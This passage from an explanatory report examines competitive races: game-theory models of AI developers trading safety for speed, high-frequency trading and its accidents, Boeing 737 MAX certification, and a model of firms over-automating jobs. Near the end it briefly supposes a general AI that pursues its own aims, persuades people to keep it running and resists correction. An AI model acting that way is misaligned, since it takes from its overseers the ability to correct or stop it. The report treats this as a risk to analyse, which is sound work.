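and the solution is the straight line *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again with a maximum of 1. For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, each team's safety is half its capability. Scores then spread over a range of 1 instead of 2, so any cut in safety buys twice as much extra chance of winning as it did under ignorance. The stronger team wins. Its capability averages 4/3, its safety averages 2/3, and the risk of disaster is 1/3.

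If everyone knows every team's capability, the outcome depends on the gap Δ between the two best teams. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake by lowering its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of just under *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *e*). Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is higher than Δ/*e*, so the leader can choose a safety level of at most Δ/*e* without being overtaken. With *e* = 1, a leader who is 0.1 ahead is limited to a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. A leader who is at least 1 ahead can be completely safe, but with two teams and μ = 2 that happens in only a quarter of races. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk of disaster is 5/12.

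The general results are as follows, writing *k* for *en* − *e* + 1.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*), or 0 if μ ≥ *en* |
| Their own capability | *x*/*k* | 1 − μ*n*/((*n* + 1)*k*) if μ < *k*; otherwise *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/(*e*(*n* + 1)) if μ < *e*; otherwise the same plus (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ) |

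With μ = 2, they give these risks:

| Teams and enmity | Nothing known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous because a team that does not know how capable it or its rivals are has to behave like an average one. Once it learns that it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, it has a reason to cut corners. Learning that it has a comfortable lead cannot offset this, since a team has no use for more than complete safety.

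The risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own, but which of the other two cases is safer depends on *e* and μ. With two teams and μ = 2, lowering *e* to 0.2 gives a risk of 12% when teams know only their own capability and just under 10% when they know everyone's. With *e* = 1 and μ = 10, the figures are about 1% and 10%. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so a disaster requires all the teams to be weak at once. When capabilities are public, even two very strong teams can cause a disaster if their capabilities are close.

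Adding teams usually raises the risk, but not always. If teams know only their own capability and *e* is 0.5, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 19% to 44% at μ = 2. At μ = 6, the same increase lowers the risk from about 2% to 0.5%, because five teams are very unlikely to all be weak.

Under private knowledge, the model's risk for two teams with μ = 2 falls only to about 8% as enmity shrinks towards zero. Teams with so little enmity barely mind losing, but a team that chose complete safety would let weaker and more careless rivals win. Fear of a careless rival can therefore keep teams racing to some extent even when they have almost no wish to beat each other.

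Armstrong and colleagues recommended more trust between teams, shared technology, mergers, and research paths on which risk-taking brings little advantage. They also saw a case for secrecy when capability or enmity is high, but warned that secrecy makes trust harder to build.

### What the model takes for granted

The percentages apply only to the model, because nobody has measured μ or *e* for real AI companies. They also depend on assumptions that may make racing look more attractive than it is.

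The most important of these assumptions is that there is a single decisive prize. The team that finishes first wins permanently, whereas a company that releases the best office software can expect a rival to release a better product within months. One reason to expect a permanent winner in AI is that the first sufficiently capable system could speed up its own improvement and stay ahead of its rivals. The value of the prize in the model therefore rests on an unexamined premise that AI improvement is self-reinforcing.

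In the model, safety work only slows a team down, although some real safety checks have benefits that make up for the delay. The model has no customers who refuse unsafe products and no regulator that sets a minimum level of safety. Each team chooses its safety level once, without being able to observe the other teams and respond, and there is no later race in which it could reward or punish them.

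The value teams assign to a disaster also matters. Enmity cannot exceed 1, so a team never prefers a disaster to a rival's success, but at *e* = 1 it considers them equally bad. That may be true of a start-up that will go bankrupt either way, but it is less plausible for a company whose managers expect to live through the disaster or die in it. If a disaster is worth −1 to every team instead of 0, each cut in safety lowers the winner's expected payoff by twice as much, and the equilibrium safety under ignorance doubles to 2μ/(*en*). With five teams, *e* = 1 and μ = 2, the risk then falls from 60% to 20%. It falls to zero if a disaster is worth −1.5.

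This calculation bears on the premise that the harm falls on others, because a team that causes a disaster in the model loses its entire prize. Teams can still race carelessly when they would suffer from a disaster themselves, as long as coming second would be about as bad for them.

Other simplifications make the model too optimistic. It assumes that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, and only once it is finished. Real companies can do damage with systems that are still in testing or that never become the best on the market.

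### Waiting, and the danger of a capable laggard

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model a race in which the two sides can wait and learn. The players are states competing for a military or political advantage, but companies face similar choices. In every period, each side may gain knowledge. It then chooses whether to deploy the most capable version of the technology it knows how to build, deploy a less capable version that it understands better, or wait. A more capable version is more likely to win, but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both sides.

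In Armstrong's race with public capabilities, a close contest is always the most dangerous. If the sides can choose to wait, whether a close contest is the most dangerous depends on how the laggard behaves. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up, so the shared risk is lower while the gap lasts. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners to get ahead, which may push the leader into taking more risk too. In that case, the danger falls when the laggard catches up. Greater enmity either has no effect or makes a disaster more likely.

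Stafford and colleagues also found that better safety technology can raise the total risk. A player who would otherwise have used a weaker version may deploy a dangerous one if it is made somewhat safer, much as better brakes may encourage a driver to go faster. Beyond a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the risk, and bitter rivals reach that level sooner than friendly ones. Cheaper safety research may therefore not help if it mainly leads companies to release systems they would have held back.

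Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that a first-mover advantage leads firms to deploy too early, and that this becomes more likely as their technologies become more similar. But a firm may also wait too long in order to learn from a rival's experiments without paying for them. Like the other advantages of a latecomer, this chance to learn weakens the claim that a firm always loses by holding back.

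### When competitors can respond to each other

The finding that knowledge is harmful depends heavily on teams choosing only once, as Fudenberg and Koh's model of a continuous race shows. In their model, a firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own capability advances and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's advances. Safety knowledge advances at a fraction *g* of the fastest possible speed of development. If the hazard λ is constant whenever the leading firm is ahead of that knowledge, lasting restraint becomes possible at λ = (1 − *g*)(α − β), and mutual racing stops being an equilibrium above λ = (1 − *g*)α.

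With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = ½, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The middle range, where firms may either race or hold back, has a width of (1 − *g*)β, so it exists only because each firm's progress hurts the other. In this range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. In one example from this range, a leader facing a rival that never slows earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it waits for the rival to catch up, and 0.3448 if it keeps racing. This small difference is enough to keep the race going. Faster safety research lowers both boundaries and makes restraint easier, but even progress close to the maximum speed does not rule out racing.

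In this model, firms can sustain restraint through a threat: each keeps to the safe pace as long as the other does, and races forever once it sees the other break away. Companies use new systems internally before releasing them, so it takes time to notice that a rival has sped up. In the middle range, restraint therefore lasts only if the delay between building a system and revealing it stays below a certain limit. With a longer delay, a firm can build too large a lead before its rival reacts. Information about capabilities is harmful in Armstrong's model because teams can use it only to decide how much to gamble, whereas here they can also use it to enforce mutual restraint.

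Even in a single contest, the effect of information depends on how much a small lead is worth. In a later model of states racing for a military technology, a small lead raises the chance of victory but does not guarantee it. When rivals in that model learn each other's strength, those that are far apart relax, and those that are level cut safety sharply. On balance, public knowledge in the model is less dangerous than private knowledge unless small leads are highly decisive. *Information Hazards in AI Races* adds that an actor who overestimates a rival may put too much into capability, a mistake that openness would correct.

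*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a deal in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Under some conditions neither side gains by breaking the deal, so it needs no outside enforcement. The idea is harder to apply to companies whose discoveries are also their products.

### Careless teams that bear the risk themselves

The computer scientist The Anh Han and several co-authors used evolutionary game theory to study races in which teams copy strategies that have worked well for others. In their baseline model, from *To regulate or not* (2019), teams that follow safety procedures pay a cost and advance at speed 1, while teams that ignore them advance at a greater speed *v*. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) divides the results into three regions.

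A simplified version of the model shows where the regions come from. Two teams compete for a prize so large that the cost of precautions is negligible. Winnings are measured per round, since a team that finishes sooner can move on to something else. Two careful teams each earn ½ on average. A careless team always finishes before a careful one and earns (1 − *p*)*v*, where *p* is the chance that it loses everything through carelessness, while the careful team earns nothing. Two careless teams each earn half of (1 − *p*)*v*.

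If *p* is below 1 − 1/*v*, two careless teams earn more than two careful ones, even after counting the failures. A team that considers a careful and a careless rival equally likely expects to earn more by being careless as long as *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*v*). With *v* = 1.5, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams are better off hurrying. Between 33% and 78%, carelessness spreads even though both teams would earn more if they were careful. Above 78%, caution spreads by itself.

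Regulation helps the teams only in the middle region. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours* reports that unconditional sanctions can hold back beneficial innovation in a short race. That conclusion depends on who suffers when something goes wrong. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) says the risk in these races falls more on individual developers or users than on everyone. If an accident could hurt millions of outsiders, a pace that suits the teams might be much too fast for the public.

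The evolutionary models assume that people respond to rivals in a particular way, and an experiment can test that assumption. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) analysed the choices of 338 people who played such a race in pairs. A safe move advanced a player one step, while an unsafe move advanced them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe move also raised the player's risk of a setback if they won or drew, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on their group. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a one-in-five chance of ending after each further round.

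The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. They had also expected a player's general attitude to risk to predict unsafe moves, and it did not. In an analysis they had not planned, the rival's moves had the clearest influence. After a rival's unsafe move, the odds that a player would choose an unsafe move were between 1.8 and 1.9 times as high in the two most detailed regressions. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but this result was statistically significant in only one of those regressions.

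This supports the idea that racing spreads from one player to another, and that a higher private risk does little to discourage it. The support is limited because the researchers looked for the pattern after their main predictions had failed. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment gives little evidence of how they would act if a mistake could ruin everyone.

### Customers, courts and a race without an end

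Companies have reasons to be careful that the teams in Armstrong's model lack. Like drug makers, they are restrained by customers, courts and regulators. Askell and colleagues point out that companies also have employees who may care how their work affects others. To study a bad case, they assume that companies seek only profit, but they warn that treating companies this way can help make them behave that way.

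Customers, courts and regulators may put less pressure on AI companies than on the makers of cars or medicines. A buyer cannot inspect a complex model, and its developer may not understand it well enough to estimate the danger. Regulators need detailed technical knowledge, and a strict national rule may lead a company to relocate. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models part of this market. An AI provider chooses how much to invest in safety and bargains over access fees with firms that use its system. Those firms then invest in safety themselves and compete for sales. Safety can raise or lower profits in this model, whereas in Armstrong's race it can only make a team fall behind.

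Askell and her co-authors also doubt that AI development has a finish line. Companies may be in a perpetual race, in which today's loser can lead next year. Such a race still rewards speed, particularly when competitors are close, but it leaves time for customers to complain, courts to rule and companies to build trust. It may also produce a dominant leader, and the further ahead a leader is, the less it gains by trading safety for speed. Armstrong's model with public capabilities implies the same thing, since a team whose lead is at least *e* can choose complete safety.

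The danger returns if progress comes in sudden leaps. A company that leapt the equivalent of ten years ahead could undermine its competitors before any market feedback reached it, and a court could not enforce a judgment after a catastrophe. Very rapid progress without a leap might have a similar effect by outpacing liability and regulation. The companies would then again be in something close to a single race for a decisive prize.

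### How many firms, and how much of the race is about the prize

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. In their model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry devotes a larger share to speed, and the risk of catastrophe once AGI arrives is higher.

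The model also has a critical number of firms, above which they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. With fewer firms, the expected value is positive. Dziuda told UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Pure self-interest could therefore lead a company to warn about AI and ask for regulation while it keeps building.

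The effect of extra resources on safety changes at the same point. More money or computing power always brings AGI closer. With few firms, it can also make the result safer, because they can spend more on both speed and safety. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe when there are few firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see advantages in mergers and in a cautious public project. In their model, a company that convincingly commits to going slower can also lead its rivals to slow down.

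*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* casts more doubt on whether one company can slow the others by example. It models three companies that each choose what share of their computing power to devote to research on more capable systems. The model covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A single rule for all three, chosen to serve their joint interest, lengthens the period to 69 months and cuts the chance to about 4%. If only one company adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow only partway towards it. Requiring all three to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety, instead of 5%, still leaves a 54% chance of catastrophe if they remain free to race.

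The model also separates the effects of the contest, the hazard and discounting. At racing speed, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A company that had no prize to lose, counted only its own third of the hazard and discounted later income by 0.25% a month would accept that speed only if the extra month reduced the hazard by no more than 0.0075. On this calculation, companies race mainly because they want to be first. Removing the contest first closes over 90% of the gap in catastrophe risk between racing and the common rule. However, that share depends on the order of removal and averages 65% over both orders, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

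The estimate depends on the 18 months and the 75%, which are judgments from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and on the assumption that racing companies devote 50% of their computing power to research. The model then sets the strength of the contest to produce that share. If the period lasts less than about 13 months, or the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no strength of contest produces it. The prize therefore plays a large role partly because of the assumption that companies already race this hard.

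## High-speed trading and civil aviation: two industries that automated under competition

In financial trading, researchers can measure the race for speed instead of assuming there is one. People handled most transactions in the 1990s. Today computers handle almost all trading in the major markets, and the fastest firms measure their lead in millionths of a second. People still write the programs and decide how much money to risk, but nobody can approve individual trades at that speed. Civil aviation also automated under competition, but far more slowly and with pilots still in the cockpit.

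### A race over public news

Latency arbitrage means profiting by reacting first to public news. Suppose a trading firm offers to sell shares of a US stock index fund for $100.00 each. The price of futures on the same index then jumps in Chicago, which makes each share worth $100.02. The firm tries to withdraw its outdated offer while other firms try to buy at the old price, and the outcome depends on which message the exchange processes first.

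Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blamed the race for speed on the design of the exchanges, which handle orders one at a time as they arrive, however small the gap between them. If six equally fast firms react at the same moment and one of them has an outdated offer posted, that firm has only a one-in-six chance of withdrawing it before another firm trades on it at its expense. Firms that post offers recover these losses by widening the spread, the difference between the prices at which they buy and sell, so other investors pay for the race.

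A firm that becomes slightly faster than the other five wins every time until they catch up. After that, each is back to one win in six and has paid for new equipment, such as microwave links or a site next to the exchange. Budish and colleagues found that competition had raised the speed needed to catch trading opportunities without making them smaller or rarer. The opportunities exist because prices that move together over minutes stop doing so over very short intervals, as the 2013 version of their paper showed. Budish and colleagues valued one such trade, between futures on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks it, at about $75 million a year.

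The total cost was harder to establish because ordinary market data leave out failed orders, so they don't show who lost a race. For *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) used data that the UK's Financial Conduct Authority had obtained through its legal powers, which included every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange. They analysed about 2.2 billion messages covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race whenever at least two participants tried to trade on or withdraw the same offer at almost the same moment, and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

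For shares in the hundred largest companies, they found an average of 537 races per company per day, about one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second). In about 4% of races the winning message arrived slightly after the first losing one, because the exchange's computers add small random delays. Races made up 22% of trading volume, but the average race was worth only about £2.

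Investors trading outside the races paid a hidden charge of 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or about 50p on a £10,000 trade. They paid a total spread of just over 3 basis points, so ending the races would make trading about 17% cheaper by this measure. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the sums at stake at £60 million a year in the UK and roughly $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is extrapolated from a single exchange and ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending on how long a race may last. Budish had also proposed the reform whose benefits the study estimates.

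The results support the premise that firms lose out when they hold back, but not the claim that they must follow or disappear. Six firms won 82% of the races, but participants outside those six posted 58% of the offers taken in races. In an extension of Budish's model, a slow firm always loses the race for its outdated offer, but it can still break even at the spread that fast firms charge.

Automation made trading cheaper, but most of the fall in costs came between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s, before firms were competing over microseconds. Defenders of high-speed trading credit it with making markets more efficient, as Romero (2015) reported in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, but the public probably gained much more from the initial automation than from the later race for speed.

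### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staffs of the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructs the best-known accident of automated trading. Markets were already falling that day over European government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, using a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had taken more than five hours to sell its first 75,000 contracts, working partly by hand and partly with programs that took account of price.

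High-speed firms were probably among the first buyers. They normally avoid large holdings, so at 2:41 they began to sell too. That raised the trading volume, and the program's rule made it sell faster. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, high-speed firms traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings, because they were passing the same contracts back and forth. The program's rule made sense only if heavy trading meant plenty of buyers, but offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level. Within four and a half minutes, the price of the contract fell by more than 5%.

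At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers returned, and the price began to recover. The program still had about 40,000 contracts to sell, more than it had sold before the pause, and it sold them in roughly six minutes while prices rose. A large sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash unless buyers were also scarce.

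Individual shares then had their own crisis. Many trading firms' systems paused automatically after extreme price moves so that staff could assess the risk, and a significant number of these firms then withdrew from the market. Some others went back to manual trading but could keep up with only some of their shares because volume had risen almost tenfold. A few sellers received one cent a share, and a few buyers paid $100,000 a share, because the only orders left were placeholders that nobody expected to be used. Most prices were back to normal by about 3 p.m., and the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades.

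The crash began with an ordinary misjudgement, when people chose a selling program that ignored price on a day when buyers were already scarce. No rival forced them to sell in 20 minutes. The misjudgement led to a crash because trading programs reacted to each other faster than buyers could return. The episode also exposed a weakness in oversight by individual companies. Each firm had good reason to stop and let its staff think, but when many stopped together, the market lost buyers it needed.

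### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, traces its failure to a program called Power Peg, which split large orders into small ones and counted the shares traded until the large order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counting function to another part of the software and did not test Power Peg again.

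In late July 2012 Knight installed new software that reused Power Peg's activation signal. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. Before the market opened on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned Power Peg, but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. When the market opened, the eighth server started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. During the crisis, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which started Power Peg on those too.

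Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute during the malfunction. Less than a year later, its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading company.

This was an ordinary software error that had been in Knight's system since 2005, and the SEC concluded that a simple second check of the servers could have prevented the disaster. The system traded so fast that the losses were ruinous before anyone could find the cause. Knight's staff could have disconnected it, but they had no clear instructions on when to do so and tried to repair it while it was still trading.

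Competition may have contributed to Knight's failure. The firm was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange, and it might have lost customers if it had not been ready on time. The SEC approved the programme on 3 July, and it opened on 1 August. But the SEC blamed weak controls rather than haste, and the missing check would have taken very little time. Knight is therefore poor evidence that rivalry makes firms cut oversight.

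The Knight accident is better evidence on who bears the harm. Knight's trades moved the prices of 37 stocks by more than 10%, and other investors gained or lost depending on which side of a trade they were on, but Knight itself took the largest loss. The prospect of such a loss had not made it careful. After a smaller accident in October 2011 cost it nearly $7.5 million, Knight made only narrow fixes to the system involved. It seems to have underestimated the danger.

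### Halts, checks and slower auctions

The exchange's own safeguard triggered the five-second trading pause in the Flash Crash. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with starting the recovery. The timing is consistent with that claim, but CME Group was assessing its own safeguard, and it is impossible to tell from one afternoon whether buyers would have returned without the pause.

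Later that month the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body proposed a halt for individual shares, which the SEC's chair outlined in testimony. Trading in an S&P 500 stock would stop across the market for five minutes if its price moved more than 10% within five minutes. The SEC and the exchanges adopted the halts as a six-month pilot, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. Unlike the firms' separate pauses, a common halt leaves no firm trading after the others have stopped. But the first fall on 6 May was in futures, which the rule did not cover, and was smaller than 10%. Halting one stock also does not stop a faulty system from trading in others.

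Automated checks can stop an order before it reaches the market. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a market access rule that requires brokers to block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. Each firm's chief executive must certify every year that its controls comply. The rule was in force when Knight failed. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. Its chief executive had certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying. In its first case under the rule, the SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of Knight's loss.

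Trading firms that race over microseconds have a competitive reason to cut checks on every order, because those checks can slow them down slightly. They have no such reason to cut a second technician's review of the servers, which does not slow any trade. A rule that requires every broker to check orders removes much of the incentive to skip the checks, provided the regulator catches firms that ignore the rule before they have an accident.

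Halts and order checks limit the damage from fast trading but don't stop firms from competing on speed. Speed bumps, short delays that an exchange adds to incoming orders, can give firms time to withdraw outdated offers, but traders can still race on other exchanges. Several exchanges proposed speed bumps between 2015 and 2019, and regulators had to rule on some of these proposals individually. Aquilina and colleagues found no broad agreement among regulators on how to respond to high-speed trading.

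Budish and colleagues proposed a more thorough change. Exchanges would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then hold an auction in which everyone trades at the same price. A tenth of a second is 100,000 microseconds, so a firm that reacts 10 microseconds sooner than its rivals benefits only if an auction closes within that gap, which would happen about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise their orders enter the same auction, where the firms have to compete on price. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish and colleagues argued that this would also make small flash crashes less likely, because more offers would be available at any one time.

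Batch auctions were still a proposal when Aquilina and colleagues measured how much money the auctions might save. Firms that profit from speed have a strong reason to defend the existing design. This weakly supports the premise that nothing stops the race, because the harm is only half a basis point. Aquilina and colleagues thought ordinary households had no need to worry about it, and governments rarely fight an industry over such a small harm.

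### Why aviation moved slowly

Hunt (2020), in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, studied how aviation, an industry in which mistakes can kill people, takes up AI. Aviation companies compete hard, but they have introduced AI cautiously. Gupta (2020), in *Research summary*, points out that they started with uses that are not critical to safety.

Aircraft certification helps explain this caution. No manufacturer can put a new airliner into service until a regulator has approved it, so a careful company does not lose its market to a rival that skips the tests. The rule works like the charge for expected damage in the example of the two firms, except that it applies before an accident.

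Aviation companies also have commercial reasons to be careful. Crashes kill their customers, attract public attention and are investigated. Airlines buy few aircraft, at great expense, and unlike most buyers of AI, they employ pilots and engineers who can judge them. When customers can recognise safety, companies can compete on it as well as on price, and can use oversight as a selling point.

Higgins, in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, estimates that civil aviation accidents have killed about 185,000 people since powered flight began. He puts the risk of dying on a US airline over the past five years at almost zero, which he credits to shared data and cooperation. This weakens any general claim that competition destroys oversight. But the industry learned much of its caution from accidents, and after each one there were still people alive who could change the rules.

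### What the Boeing 737 MAX adds

Certification did not prevent two fatal crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, an aircraft developed under severe pressure from Airbus. Boeing launched the MAX, a new version of an existing aircraft, in response to the Airbus A320neo. It added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. In October 2018, a 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, one flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 on board.

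After an 18-month investigation, the majority staff of a US House committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report identified five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions about design and performance, a culture of concealment, conflicts of interest, and Boeing's influence over its regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). It traced the production pressure to competition with the A320neo, and said this pressure led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep the programme on schedule. Rick Larsen, who chaired the House aviation subcommittee, said that senior managers had installed countdown clocks in conference rooms (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane crashes*).

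The pressure also affected the regulator. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020), the investigators found that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. The FAA also relied on Boeing employees to do some of its safety work, and they did not always alert the agency to possible problems.

An accident counts as evidence for the arms-race argument only if it would have been less likely without rivals. By that test, the 737 MAX is much stronger evidence than Knight Capital. It shows a company cutting corners to keep up in an industry where safety attracts customers and failure is expensive. But the evidence is a judgement by the staff of one political party, and competition cannot explain everything they found. Engineers can make faulty assumptions without a deadline, and a company with no rivals may still hide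 its mistakes.

The case also qualifies the premise that nothing stops the race. Regulators failed to act on warnings raised during the approval process, and the FAA did not prevent the crashes, but aviation authorities around the world grounded the aircraft within days of the second one. They could do this because they already had the power, the planes were easy to identify, and two similar crashes within five months had made the danger public and hard to ignore.

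### Why general AI may be harder to stop

Trading programs and flight-control software do a narrow range of things. MCAS, which could push an aircraft's nose down at the wrong moment, could not write software or persuade someone to keep it running. These accidents therefore don't show whether people could correct a general AI system that pursued its own aims. Hunt also noted that AI is harder to certify because developers release new versions much faster than aircraft makers do, and because machine-learning models are more opaque than traditional software.

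An order also has to pass through an exchange, which can record it, pause trading and sometimes cancel the trade afterwards, and an airliner needs an aviation authority's permission to carry passengers. But an AI developer can use a new system inside the company before anyone outside has examined it. AI laws and proposed waiting periods are too recent to have a record like aviation's. Some possible harms from AI would also be harder to notice than a plane crash and harder to reverse than a share trade.

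The speed of light also limits the trading race. Light travels only about 300 metres in a microsecond, so firms that win by 5 to 10 microseconds have little time left to save. Faster trading programs also do not design their successors, whereas AI systems that automate AI research could, which could leave regulators less and less time to learn from each generation.

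## Companies that replace staff with AI because their rivals do

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary and that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. *The AI Layoff Trap* treats the cuts as an early sign of an arms race in ordinary business. In its mathematical model, firms replace so many workers that they damage their own sales, even though they all foresee the damage.

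### Why each firm cuts too many jobs

Several identical firms sell the same product, and each can replace any share of its staff with AI. The workers are also customers. A replaced worker who does not find equally well-paid work spends less, and all the firms share the lost sales equally. The firm that replaced the worker keeps the whole saving but bears only its share of the lost sales.

Let *s* be the saving per job, ℓ the sales that all the firms together lose per job, and *N* the number of firms. Automating the first job raises a firm's profit if *s* is greater than ℓ/*N*, or equivalently if *N* is greater than ℓ/*s*. The firms as a group gain only if *s* is greater than ℓ.

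Suppose seven firms each have 100 jobs that pay 1 unit, and AI can do a job for 0.3, so the saving per job, *s*, is 0.7. Displaced workers recover 30% of their pay through new jobs or benefits, and workers spend half their income on these firms' product. Each lost job then reduces a worker's income by 0.7 and the firms' combined sales by 0.35, but the firm that automated the job loses only 0.05 in sales. The extra cost of automating one more job rises steadily from 0 for the first to 1 for the last. With these values, which come from one of the paper's illustrations, each firm automates 65 jobs, but would automate only 35 if the firms decided together.

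The table shows how one firm's profit changes compared with a market in which nobody automates.

| The firm's choice | Other six automate 35 jobs each | Other six automate 65 jobs each |
|---|---|---|
| Automate 35 jobs | +6.1 | −2.9 |
| Automate 65 jobs | +10.6 | +1.6 |

A firm earns 4.5 more by automating 65 jobs than by automating 35, whatever the others do. If they all automate 65, each earns 4.5 less than if they had all stopped at 35. Workers' income per firm, including what they recover elsewhere, also falls, from 100 to 75.5 if the firms stop at 35 and to 54.5 if they go on to 65.

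Owners in this example still do slightly better than with no automation. They would do worse if AI cost 0.8 per job, because the saving would be only 0.2 and the lost sales would still be 0.35. A monopolist would then automate nothing, but two or more competing firms would still automate. If every job were equally easy to automate, each of the seven firms would replace all its workers and end up 15 units poorer than at the start.

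More competition makes the problem worse, since each firm bears a smaller share of the lost sales. With the original values, a monopolist automates 35 jobs, two firms automate about 53 each, and firms in a very crowded market automate 70.

In the basic model, no firm replaces staff because its rivals do, since its best choice is the same whether or not they do. Firms compete for customers only in an extension of the model where AI also produces more per job than a person. Each firm then automates further to win market share, but because they all do this, no firm's share changes. Better AI therefore widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group.

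### Which remedies work in the model

*The AI Layoff Trap* tests six remedies. Its formulas give these results for the seven firms:

| Remedy | Jobs each firm automates | Best number for the firms as a group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 35 |
| Universal basic income | 65 | 35 |
| Tax on profits | 65 | 35 |
| Workers receive all the profits | 61 | 35 |
| Retraining, so that displaced workers recover 60% of their pay | 67 | 50 |
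| Agreement among four of the seven firms | 50 inside the agreement, 65 outside | 35 |
| Tax of 0.30 on each automated job | 35 | 35 |

A universal basic income gives everybody the same payment whether or not firms automate. It raises sales and protects people from poverty, but it doesn't change what a firm gains by replacing one more worker. A tax on profits takes the same percentage whatever the firm decides, so the most profitable choice stays the same. Giving workers a share of the profits restores some of their spending, but other firms still bear most of the lost sales.

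Retraining makes automation less harmful without slowing it down. If displaced workers recovered all their pay, firms would automate 70 jobs, which would also be the best number. If they moved into better-paid work, firms would automate too little, because each firm would receive only a small part of the extra spending its automation created.

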